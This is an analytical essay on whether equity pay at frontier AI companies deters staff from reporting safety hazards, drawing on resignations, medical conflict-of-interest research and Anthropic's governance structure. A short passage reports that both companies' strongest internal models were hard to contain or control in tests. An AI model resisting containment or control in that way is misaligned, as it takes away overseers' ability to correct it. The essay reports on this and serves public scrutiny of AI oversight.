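None of these policies changes ordinary vesting. Transformer points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that dismissed staff could lose lucrative future payouts. An employee who trusts the ban on retaliation has less to fear, but many don't seem to trust it. Many current and former insiders interviewed for *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences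 rather than overt retaliation like termination".

If most staff share that expectation, the threat of forfeiture may matter less than the earlier calculation suggested. An employee whose manager moves her to a dull project keeps her job, and her shares continue to vest. But she may miss a promotion or receive a smaller grant the following year, which would be harder to prove and harder for a policy to prevent.

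### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote on X that neither was acting responsibly. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

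Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' equity started to vest after six. The size of his grant isn't public. If it was worth $8 million and vested evenly over four years, staying until November would have given him an eighth of it, or $1 million. He would have had to work another three and a half years for the other $7 million.

Coxon's resignation shows that the threat of forfeiture doesn't stop everyone, even when waiting two months would avoid part of the loss. Giving up the equity also made his warning more credible. Burry had accused AI companies of using fear to build hype before their listings, but Coxon could answer, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

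He still held equity in OpenAI. That may have made the loss at Anthropic easier to bear and given him an interest in harming OpenAI's main rival. But he criticised both companies in the same posts, which seems unlikely to raise the value of his OpenAI shares.

Coxon also did not expose a hidden hazard. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. His case is therefore little evidence of whether someone with a large stake would publish a bad test result.

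Coxon's resignation also can't show how many people keep quiet for fear of forfeiting equity. It would look the same whether twenty of his colleagues at Anthropic agreed with him and wanted to leave but stayed for the money, or none of them wanted to leave. Forfeiture would strongly affect whether people leave in the first case and would hardly matter in the second.

### People who stayed and people who left later

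Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.) He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

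Hubinger, a senior employee, was able to say publicly, ten weeks before the listing, that his company was unprepared for the most serious risk its technology posed. That counts against the idea that equity makes senior employees stay silent. But Anthropic has presented itself since its founding as a company that takes these dangers seriously, so he was not contradicting its public position. He would have taken a bigger risk by revealing a failed test that the company wanted to keep secret.

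Neel Nanda was the only current employee to sign the Right to Warn letter under his own name. He still works at Google DeepMind, where he leads a team that studies how models work internally. Two former OpenAI employees who signed, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. Speaking out doesn't always end a career in frontier AI, though a rival may be especially willing to hire OpenAI's critics. Coxon, who criticised both companies, might have had fewer offers if he had wanted to stay in the industry.

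Other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, and Mills presumed that their stock had vested. If so, some of them may have waited for it to vest before resigning. But companies often give long-serving staff new grants before the old ones finish vesting, so someone who leaves after six years may still give up a lot of unvested stock.

Many people leave without a public protest. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that only about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 at OpenAI who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. He thought people were "individually giving up". Only five former OpenAI employees had signed the Right to Warn letter by name, and one of those had left in 2021. The others who left may have stayed quiet to protect their equity, but they may also have had nothing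 to add or wanted a different job.

### Staff fears in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's listing, Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed it was safe to release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

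Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Some of these employees are among the people with the most to gain from a successful launch. If many of them think their best models are too dangerous to release, their equity has not led them to dismiss the danger. It may still have led some of their colleagues to dismiss it, and "many" could mean fifty people or a thousand.

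Talking to a reporter anonymously protects an employee from dismissal, but not from a fall in the share price. Anthropic's shares closed just below the offer price on the day of the Axios report, when most of the staff's shares were still under the lock-up. Ten days later, the price was far above the offer. Any damage from the report didn't last, so employees who expect a warning to cost them a lot of money may be overestimating its effect.

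### Counting the people who said nothing

Many former OpenAI staff had signed an agreement that banned them from ever criticising the company or mentioning the agreement itself. An outsider who searched for criticism by former staff in 2023 would not have known this, and could easily have mistaken their silence for satisfaction.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) found no publicly reported whistleblowing or retaliation at Anthropic between its summer and November 2025 reviews. This may mean that Anthropic handled every concern well, or that employees were afraid to raise them.

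AIWI has collected 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of AI company insiders raising concerns, and found that anonymous reports through journalists had become much more common than public ones. The collection can show how people spoke up and what they lost by doing so, but it can't show what proportion of people with a concern spoke up. For example, if ten people reported a hazard at each of two companies, each company would add ten cases to the list, even if those ten were half of the people who knew about the hazard at one company and one in twenty at the other.

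Lawsuits identified companies accused of misreporting whether or not an employee had spoken up, so Call and colleagues could estimate how often employees exposed false accounts. Investigators could similarly study AI hazards that come to light without an employee speaking up. For example, when METR found in a test that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, some employees presumably already knew. An investigator could ask who knew, whether they had told anyone, and how much unvested equity they held at the time.

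AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate reports and which channels people use. Equity isn't among the listed topics, and AIWI plans to publish the results but not to compare companies. Because the survey relies on volunteers, who may be unusually worried or unusually willing to talk, it could help explain why some people keep quiet but couldn't measure how many do.

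A random sample of employees would give a better estimate, especially if the survey let people answer without admitting anything. In one established method, each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 56% say yes to "Have you kept quiet about a serious safety concern?", about 50 of those percentage points come from the coin. The other 6 come from the half who answered truthfully, which implies that about 12% of employees have kept quiet. Nobody can tell whether a particular person who said "yes" has kept quiet, because the coin may have produced that answer.

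Companies already have some of the records needed to test whether the risk of forfeiting equity delays people from speaking up or resigning. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wants them to publish how often staff use internal reporting channels and what happens to each report. OpenAI had not committed to doing so when Transformer wrote about this in December 2025. An independent researcher with access to those reports could compare their dates with employees' vesting dates. If forfeiture does delay people, resignations over safety at Anthropic should be rare just before the six-month mark and jump just after it, by more than resignations for other reasons. OpenAI has abolished its vesting cliff, so its recent recruits should show no such jump.

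The best comparison would be between colleagues who learn of the same failed test at the same time. One might be a week away from a large vesting date and another a week past it, only because they joined the company on different days. If employees who had just passed the date were consistently more likely to report the failure, the risk of forfeiting equity would be the most likely reason.

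## Financial stakes and safety decisions

Someone has to judge that a model failed a safety test before anyone can report the failure. At an AI company, evaluators interpret the results and leaders decide whether the model is safe enough to release. Both may own shares that would lose value if the release were delayed. Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades, because the people who judge whether a drug is safe and effective often have financial ties to its manufacturer.

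### Sponsored trials and favourable results

In 2003, Justin Bekelman, Yan Li and Cary Gross published a review of 37 studies of financial conflicts of interest in medical research. Eight of the studies, covering 1,140 pieces of original research in total, compared the conclusions of industry-funded research with those of other research. The industry-funded research was much more likely to reach pro-industry conclusions (odds ratio 3.60). At that ratio, if half of the other research reached such conclusions, about 78% of the industry-funded research did.

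Andreas Lundh and colleagues found a smaller gap in a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. They used 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with those with other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67% of the sponsored ones would.

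The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual measures of quality and did better at blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But a company can run a careful trial and still favour its own drug, for example by comparing it with too low a dose of a competitor's. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83), so some of the bias probably entered when researchers interpreted their data.

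Safety decisions depend on evidence of harm, and Lundh and colleagues had too few papers on harms to reach a clear answer. In 1998, Henry Stelfox and colleagues studied articles on whether calcium-channel blockers, a class of heart and blood pressure drugs, were dangerous. Of the authors who supported the drugs, 96% had financial relationships with companies that made them, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics. The companies may have hired doctors who already trusted the drugs, so the money may not have changed anyone's mind.

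Equity enriches researchers personally, unlike a grant that pays for their research. Rosa Ahn and colleagues tried to separate the effects of funding and personal ties in a 2017 study of 195 drug trials. Results were positive in 78% of trials whose lead investigator had a personal financial tie to the drug's manufacturer, compared with 52% of the other trials. The association remained after adjusting for who funded the trial. However, only 10% of lead investigators reported owning stock, while 39% reported payments for advice or consulting, so the study is weak evidence about stock in particular.

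### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Bekelman and colleagues reported that about two-thirds of academic institutions held equity in start-ups that sponsored research at those same institutions. The University of Pennsylvania was one such institution in 1999, when 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in one of its gene therapy trials.

Gelsinger had a mild form of an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and drugs controlled it, and he did not expect the trial to cure him. Its purpose was to find a safe dose of a treatment that might save newborns with the severe form. On 13 September, doctors infused his liver with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

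James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, helped lead the trial. He had founded Genovo, a company that gave the institute about $4 million a year in return for rights to its discoveries. Wilson held up to 30% of Genovo's stock and the university about 5%. When another company bought Genovo in 2000, Wilson received stock worth about $13.5 million and the university received about $1.4 million.

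The FDA found serious faults in how the researchers ran the trial. Gelsinger's ammonia level before the infusion was above the trial's limit. The researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier participants, and the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar virus. The Justice Department later alleged that the earlier side effects should have stopped the trial. In 2005, the university and a children's hospital in Washington that had also taken part together paid just over $1 million to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing.

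Gelsinger's family alleged in a lawsuit that the researchers had not properly explained their financial interests. The consent form disclosed that Wilson and the university had an interest in the trial's success, but not its size. The university settled privately with the family, and an outside panel it had appointed urged it to review its policy on such holdings. None of the inquiries established that the stakes had caused the errors, and Wilson denied that money had influenced him.

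Wilson would have had strong reasons to continue even without shares. Success would have made him famous, and he believed the treatment could save children's lives. People also remember this case because a patient died, and nobody has counted the trials that investigators with similar stakes stopped in time. The case is therefore better evidence that owning shares is a risk than that Wilson's shares caused his decision to continue. After the case, some medical bodies barred investigators from owning shares in companies whose treatments they tested.

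### Chief executives' options and product recalls

*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) studied chief executives of companies much larger than the one in which Wilson, a scientist, held a founder's stake. It found that companies that paid their chief executives a larger proportion in stock options were more likely to recall a product later, and recalled products more often.

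Gilroy's *Throwing caution to the wind* (2015), an announcement from the researchers' university, describes a study of 386 chief executives of public companies regulated by the FDA between 2004 and 2011. The researchers measured stock options as a proportion of pay over two years, valued at the grant date, and counted product recalls in the following year. They explained that options make chief executives favour aggressiveness over thoroughness, which leads to more mistakes in designing, making and distributing products.

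The options were granted before the recalls, so the recalls can't have caused the grants. But boards often grant options because they want a bolder strategy. Such a board may also hire a bold chief executive and approve faster launches, which would lead to more recalls even if the company paid her entirely in cash. Companies with many new products may both grant more options and have more to recall. The researchers did not assign pay at random, so they could not rule out every such explanation.

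Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. A recall shows that a company sold a faulty product, but also that it admitted the fault. A chief executive who hid defects would have fewer recalls than one who looked for them. If options encouraged executives to hide defects as well as to rush, the study would understate the harm.

The link was weaker for long-serving chief executives and nearly absent for founders. Wowak and colleagues suggested that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. Founders also tend to own a lot of shares, which gives them more to lose when a gamble fails. In the earlier example of a rushed launch, the option holder gained $20 on average while the shareholder lost $5. Adam Wowak, the lead author, told Gilroy that restricted stock arguably offers a more balanced trade-off for the same reason, but the study did not test this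 idea.

These exceptions matter for AI because founders lead nearly all the frontier companies. Amodei at Anthropic, Altman at OpenAI, Musk at xAI, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind all helped found the companies they run. Anthropic's founders also hold most of their wealth in shares. The study therefore gives little reason to expect options to make these leaders reckless. It would be more relevant if one of them were replaced by a hired chief executive whose options had an exercise price near the current share price.

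### Who decides whether to release a model

An equity stake can affect a release only through someone who influences the decision. If postponing a model by two months lowered Anthropic's share price by 5% from its $83 offer price, a founder with 237 million shares would lose nearly $1 billion. A safety evaluator and a recruiter with $10 million each in stock would both lose $500,000, but the recruiter has no say in the launch.

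Leaders have the most influence and usually the largest financial stakes. In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy left the final judgement to its chief executive, Amodei, and its responsible scaling officer, Kaplan, both co-founders. Their losses would be enormous but would hardly change how they live. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each co-founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. If a founder keeps that pledge, about $200 million of a $1 billion loss would be her own, and the rest would fall on the causes she supports. She might still care a great deal about those causes, especially if she thought her donations would save lives.

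OpenAI has a more detailed procedure. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A safety committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

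Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he received none when the company restructured in October 2025. Kokotajlo and other former employees nevertheless accused OpenAI under his leadership of putting speed ahead of safety. Altman may have expected to receive shares eventually, but a desire for power or fame, or to beat competitors, could also make a leader hurry.

The foundation owns 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the October 2025 valuation. A 5% fall in the company's value would cost the foundation $6.5 billion that it could have spent on charity. Its position is similar to that of the University of Pennsylvania, which had to supervise Wilson's research while it owned part of his company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, "it's hard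 not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, but the foundation itself still has a financial interest in the company.

It is less clear what happens at Anthropic if directors and executives disagree. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thought the filing showed who could pause a release, and urged investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on a release.

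Even a board with clear authority would depend on the company's evaluators. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, so although they can ask hard questions, they need someone to explain what a strange test result means.

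Evaluators don't decide whether to launch a model, but they influence the decision by choosing tests, deciding when a result is worth repeating and writing the summary that leaders read. The medical reviews give the most reason for concern about the summary, since sponsored studies often reached conclusions more favourable than their results supported. An AI evaluator could likewise report every number accurately but understate the risk. Owning shares could encourage this, but an evaluator paid only a salary would also know which conclusion her managers hoped for.

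Most other employees have very little individual influence on a release, but they could affect one by acting together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

### The OpenAI staff letter

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three of the four directors who voted to remove him held no equity in the company. Within three days, hundreds of employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and more than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

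When Altman was dismissed, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a tender offer for employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. His dismissal put the sale in doubt, and employees who had expected to sell could have lost millions of dollars. The sale went ahead in early 2024, after Altman had returned.

Employees had other reasons to sign. The board gave them almost no explanation, and many were loyal to Altman or feared that the company would collapse. In the letter, they accused the directors of undermining OpenAI's mission. Microsoft had also promised to hire the staff and match their pay, so they risked less by threatening to leave than it seemed. *Business Insider* later reported that many employees did not want to work for Microsoft, that some felt pressure from colleagues to sign, and that long-serving staff with a lot of equity had drafted the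 letter.

A wish to sell equity in that tender offer can't explain why most of OpenAI's newer employees signed. The company had about 375 employees in January 2023, so more than half of its staff in November had been there for less than a year. At the time, equity began to vest only after twelve months, so these newcomers had no vested units to sell. Even if all 70 or so people who did not sign were newcomers, more than four-fifths of the newcomers signed. They may still have wanted to protect the future value of their grants, or to avoid standing out.

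Employees without shares have also protested to bring back a dismissed boss. In 2014, staff at Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, stopped work after its board removed Arthur T. Demoulas as chief executive. The company did have a generous profit-sharing plan. The protests and a customer boycott continued until he agreed to buy out the relatives who had removed him.

The employees may not have thought they were choosing between money and safety. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, writes that the dismissal was reportedly due in part to safety concerns, but an independent review found that a breakdown in trust prompted it. With so little information, an employee who cared about safety could have signed in good conscience.

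The letter is therefore good evidence of how much power staff have when they threaten to leave together, but weaker evidence that equity made them do it. They had that power because the company could not operate without them. The pending sale gave them a shared reason to use it quickly, and the directors without equity had no way to resist.

In a paper covered in Gioino's article, Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed, the board members who cared most about safety left, and prominent safety researchers later left too. On this view, a board with the legal right to stop a company also needs enough support among investors and employees to use that right.

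### Founders, staff and Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's employees may be able to influence the company's decisions by voting as well as by threatening to leave. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, chooses most of the company's directors. Tallarita told NPR that if those directors wanted to delay a model for more tests, the founders and employees could vote together to end the trust's control.

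These are the main voting rules, as NPR and Lichtenberg describe them:

| Decision | Votes required |
|---|---|
| Electing four of the seven directors | The trust, through a single Class T share |
| Electing the other three directors, and most other shareholder votes | The founders' joint company effectively decides, because its single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes |
| Deciding how to vote the Class F share | Most of the founders; if they cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same way as the public's |
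| Dissolving the trust | All seven co-founders, plus a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights |

The difference between the last two rows protects the trust. Four founders can control an ordinary shareholder vote, but a single founder can prevent the other six from dissolving the trust. The founders' voting power also doesn't depend on their wealth. Each could give away nearly all of their shares and keep the same vote until the Class F share lapses, which happens once the number of founders in the joint company has been below three for 90 days.

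It is unclear from NPR's account which shares count towards the shareholder majority, and this determines whether employees' votes could affect the result. If the Class F share counts, the founders already have a majority. If only ordinary shares count, founders and employees probably could not win without other shareholders. The founders own about 9% of Anthropic's shares, and even if every outstanding option and stock unit became a share, the two groups together would hold only about a fifth. Their proportion of the votes would be higher, because some large investors hold non-voting shares, but it would probably still be less than half.

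Employees may also have a say through Class E, their special class of stock, which carries votes on "specified protections" (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees", which would be consistent with Class E holders having a vote on ending the trust. Class E stock has no economic value, so an employee's vote need not be proportional to her wealth. If each employee had an equal vote, those with less than $10 million in equity would make up almost half of the electorate.

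Investors used to have more power over Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2023, the lawyers who helped design the trust explained that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would grow over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the trust had not shown it could do anything stockholders disliked. Outside investors can no longer end the trust alone because all seven founders must now agree, but this also makes the founders' own interests more important.

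Fried thinks the power to end the trust is an advantage. He told Gioino before the listing that it would stop the trust's directors from going too far, because they would not want investors to remove them. That could prevent a crisis like OpenAI's. However, the threat of removal could also persuade directors to approve a launch they would otherwise have delayed, without a vote or dispute that outsiders could see.

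The trust can also lose control of the board without being dissolved. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant on 7 October 2026, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the rules before the listing, Amodei could break a tie as chief executive, so while the seat was vacant, he and the two other directors elected by shareholders could have outvoted the trust's directors without needing anything from employees.

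Founders and employees have not tried to remove the trust, and owning equity would not make every employee want to. A 5% fall in the share price would cut the value of the $232 billion of options and stock units by about $11.6 billion, but a disaster after a hasty launch could cost far more. Many employees told Axios in November that they considered their strongest models unsafe to release, so some might support the trust.

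Commercial pressure would also remain if employees owned no equity. Mowshowitz estimated Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and took the filing to mean that the company would slow its development only if the rest of the industry did too. Amodei argued on the day of the listing that the money it raised made the company better able to resist business pressure. The sale raised enough to cover a short delay, but the computing commitments are about ten times that amount.

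### Hiring for commitment

The kind of people Anthropic hires matters if employees may one day vote on the trust or threaten to leave over a safety decision. Amodei has reportedly worried that the company's enormous financial incentives could make it harder to keep staff who are committed to its mission. According to Fore, interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless as a result.

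On Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, one candidate recalled answering honestly that such a collapse would be unwelcome. The candidate wanted to do good and stay ethical while building a business that could last. Someone who cares mostly about money could give that answer, but so could someone who thinks a bankrupt company can't make AI safer, and an interviewer would have to guess the candidate's motive.

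The question is also about feelings, but the company needs to know how people would act. An employee could be miserable about losing $10 million and still vote for a delay. Another might expect to accept the loss and then oppose the delay. Bocchiaro's experiment gives a reason to doubt such optimistic predictions, because students in it greatly overestimated how many people would report an unethical request. Anthropic could learn more by checking whether candidates' answers predicted later behavior, such as how often they raised safety concerns, but it has not published such a comparison.

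Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei also played a part. The departures presumably left OpenAI's remaining staff less worried about safety on average, years before its equity was worth nearly as much as it is now. A company can therefore lose its most cautious researchers mainly for reasons other than money.

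Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. They may be more critical than those who stayed, but they are also freer to speak. Their accounts do not separate the effect of equity from that of rapid growth.

Outsiders have criticized Anthropic more harshly. Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew believed Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing and demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. They objected to the company's strategy, which its founders chose and might have pursued just as hard on ordinary salaries.

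An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to make safety something AI companies compete on, and that it remained "true to our vision" of putting safety and humans at the centre. The spokesperson was describing the company's intentions, while the former employees were describing its staff. Both could be right if the founders' views had stayed the same but newer hires were less likely to share them. In that case, a vote on the trust could be decided by employees who joined during the boom, when candidates already knew how valuable the shares might become.

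## Rules and pay designs that weaken the conflict

Even if a company can't be sure of hiring people who would put safety ahead of money, it can reduce what they lose by doing so. It can pay them differently, give up some of its power over their shares, or let outsiders check its work. Governments can protect and pay people who report hazards.

### Early vesting and late selling

In the earlier example, the researcher with $40 million in shares had more to fear from dismissal than from a fall in the share price. Faster vesting would reduce how much she would lose if dismissed. But she can sell her shares once they vest, and if she does, a later failure costs her nothing.

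To address this problem for executives, Jesse Fried and his Harvard colleague Lucian Bebchuk proposed in 2010 separating the date when equity vests from the date when its owner may sell it. Under such a scheme, a researcher could own her shares outright within months, and keep them even if the company dismissed her, but would have to wait five years to sell them.

| How she holds the $40 million | Expected loss from going public, at a 30% risk of dismissal | Loss if a later failure halves the share price |
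|---|---|---|
| $24m in vested and $16m in unvested shares | $5.8m | $20m |
| $24m in cash from shares she has sold, and $16m in unvested shares | $5.1m | $8m |
| All vested and sold | $0 | $0 |
| All vested, with no sales for five years | $1.1m | $20m |

The last design keeps her interest in preventing a failure and removes most of the penalty for speaking. But the company would lose its main way to keep staff, since a rival could hire her the day after her shares vested. She also couldn't live on the money if she resigned. And in the experiment by Rose and colleagues, restrictions on selling could discourage managers from reporting when no large reward was available.

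Most of the evidence on longer holding periods concerns executives. In a 2017 paper, Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal found that companies whose shareholders narrowly approved proposals for long-term executive pay later performed better and invested more in innovation than companies whose shareholders narrowly rejected such proposals. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found that growth in research spending slowed in quarters when more of a chief executive's equity was due to vest. A five-year holding period might therefore only postpone the temptation to protect the share price, unless the shares unlocked in small steps.

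After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators imposed a tougher version on banks. They made senior bankers wait up to seven years for part of their bonuses, and told banks to reserve the right to take pay back after misconduct or serious failures of risk management. An AI company could likewise take pay back from a leader who hid a hazard. But OpenAI's old exit terms also let the company cancel equity, and they discouraged criticism. Someone independent of management would therefore have to decide when to take pay back, and speaking up could not be grounds for doing so.

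### Cash for the people who run the tests

American rules forbid accountants from owning shares in a company they audit. An AI company could apply the same principle to its safety evaluators by paying them in cash instead of shares.

Anthropic could easily afford to replace its evaluators' equity. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Replacing the equity of 200 evaluators on that pay would cost $49 million to $64 million a year, less than half a day's revenue for Anthropic.

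Evaluators paid in cash instead of equity might lose much more than the company would. The options multiplied in value between January 2024 and the listing, while cash equal to their January 2024 value would not have grown that way. Unless the company paid evaluators a large premium, ambitious researchers would have a reason to build models instead of testing them.

The cash would also have to be unconditional, or evaluators could again be threatened with forfeiture. They would lose their financial interest in preventing failures that hurt the share price, but the company could reward them for finding hazards. In Omar and Stewart's research, pay for individual performance did not harm internal auditors' objectivity.

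### Selling, blind trusts and recusal

Employees of a listed company can reduce their own exposure by selling shares as they vest and buying a broad index fund. To do this, OpenAI's staff would need more frequent tender offers, open to everyone on the same terms. Swapping one AI company's shares for another's would help less, since a discovery that led governments to slow AI development would probably hurt all AI companies.

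Politicians often put their investments in a blind trust, whose manager buys and sells without telling them. This does little to weaken the conflict for someone with a single huge holding, because she knows what she put in. American ethics rules for officials therefore treat an asset as blind only once the trustee has sold it or it has become almost worthless. A trustee for Anthropic staff could not sell most of their shares until the lock-up ended, and employees usually can't transfer unvested shares at all.

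Recusal means stepping aside from a decision. US federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances, with exceptions for some small holdings. At a frontier AI company, the same rule would disqualify nearly all senior staff from nearly every release decision. Recusal could work only if people without shares made the final decision, and even they would rely on evaluators' reports.

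Holden Karnofsky, who used to direct grants for the foundation Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He took a job with no authority over grants. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) explained that she had kept some of her equity because it carried important voting rights, and because he could not claim to be impartial about a company his wife ran even if she owned none of it. The first reason is weaker now, because since the listing the founders' voting power has not depended on how many shares they keep. The second would apply to any leader whose reputation and friendships depend on the company.

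### Joe Carlsmith's choice

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had to decide whether to take equity when he joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance of AI destroying humanity's future in the double digits, as a percentage, and thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the AI race. He acknowledged that equity could make him less inclined to push for anything that hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving or seeing the shares lose their value.

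A reader replied that he should not take the equity, because someone who evaluates Claude's design should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training is unsafe. It will rarely be obvious that a particular decision endangers humanity, and even honourable people can rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing equity would remove much of it, but he planned to accept equity for the time being. He could give much of the money away, and he also valued security, the freedom to choose later jobs or fund his own projects, and the ability to help his family. Refusing equity would not remove every bias, since an employee might keep quiet to protect a cash salary.

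He was also unsure which norm to encourage. One possibility was to pay safety staff as much as their colleagues, but in cash. But if companies kept paying in equity and the public expected only safety staff to refuse it, those staff would take a large pay cut. Researchers who cared about both safety and money might then choose to work on making models more capable instead.

Another Anthropic employee said that equity hardly affected their decisions and that colleagues and friends were a much larger source of bias. That may be true, but the employee may be no better a judge of this than the biologists who played down their commercial motives. A further argument for keeping equity was that colleagues may find a warning more persuasive if the person giving it would lose money too.

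The case for refusing equity is strongest for people whose judgement outsiders have to trust. Outsiders can check whether an evaluator owns shares, but not whether the shares have affected her conclusions. Carlsmith said he might give up his equity later if his role or the situation changed. Giving it up gets harder as the share price rises, and Anthropic's valuation more than quadrupled between its February 2026 tender offer and its listing.

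### Giving the shares away

Many of Carlsmith's colleagues also plan to give equity away. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). For every share pledged, the company adds three for long-serving employees and one for newer ones. *TechCrunch* estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more at $95 a share.

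An employee who irrevocably gives away a share can no longer get richer from it, but she may still want its price to rise. Suppose a long-serving employee with $10 million in stock pledges half of it, and the company adds three times as much stock as she pledged, so that her charities will receive $20 million. If the share price falls by 10%, she loses $500,000 instead of $1 million, but the charities lose $2 million. If she values a dollar for the charities at more than 25 cents for herself, the pledge gives her a bigger stake in the share price than she had before.

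Unlike a shareholder interested only in money, a donor who wants to help strangers has a reason to care about those a dangerous model might harm. But a good cause can also make motivated reasoning easier. For example, an employee who would be ashamed to support a hasty launch to get rich might support one to pay for vaccines.

Refusing equity may also do little to weaken the conflict for someone who supports the same charities as her colleagues, because a fall in the share price would still cost those charities billions. The Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith made this point.

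Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. That share was worth nearly $80 billion at the private share price in October (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*) and $112 billion at the offer price when the company listed (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Because the founders can change their minds, they could still profit personally from this equity, and they may also want it to be worth more so that they can give more.

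Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a baseline, so the fund's size depends even more on the share price.

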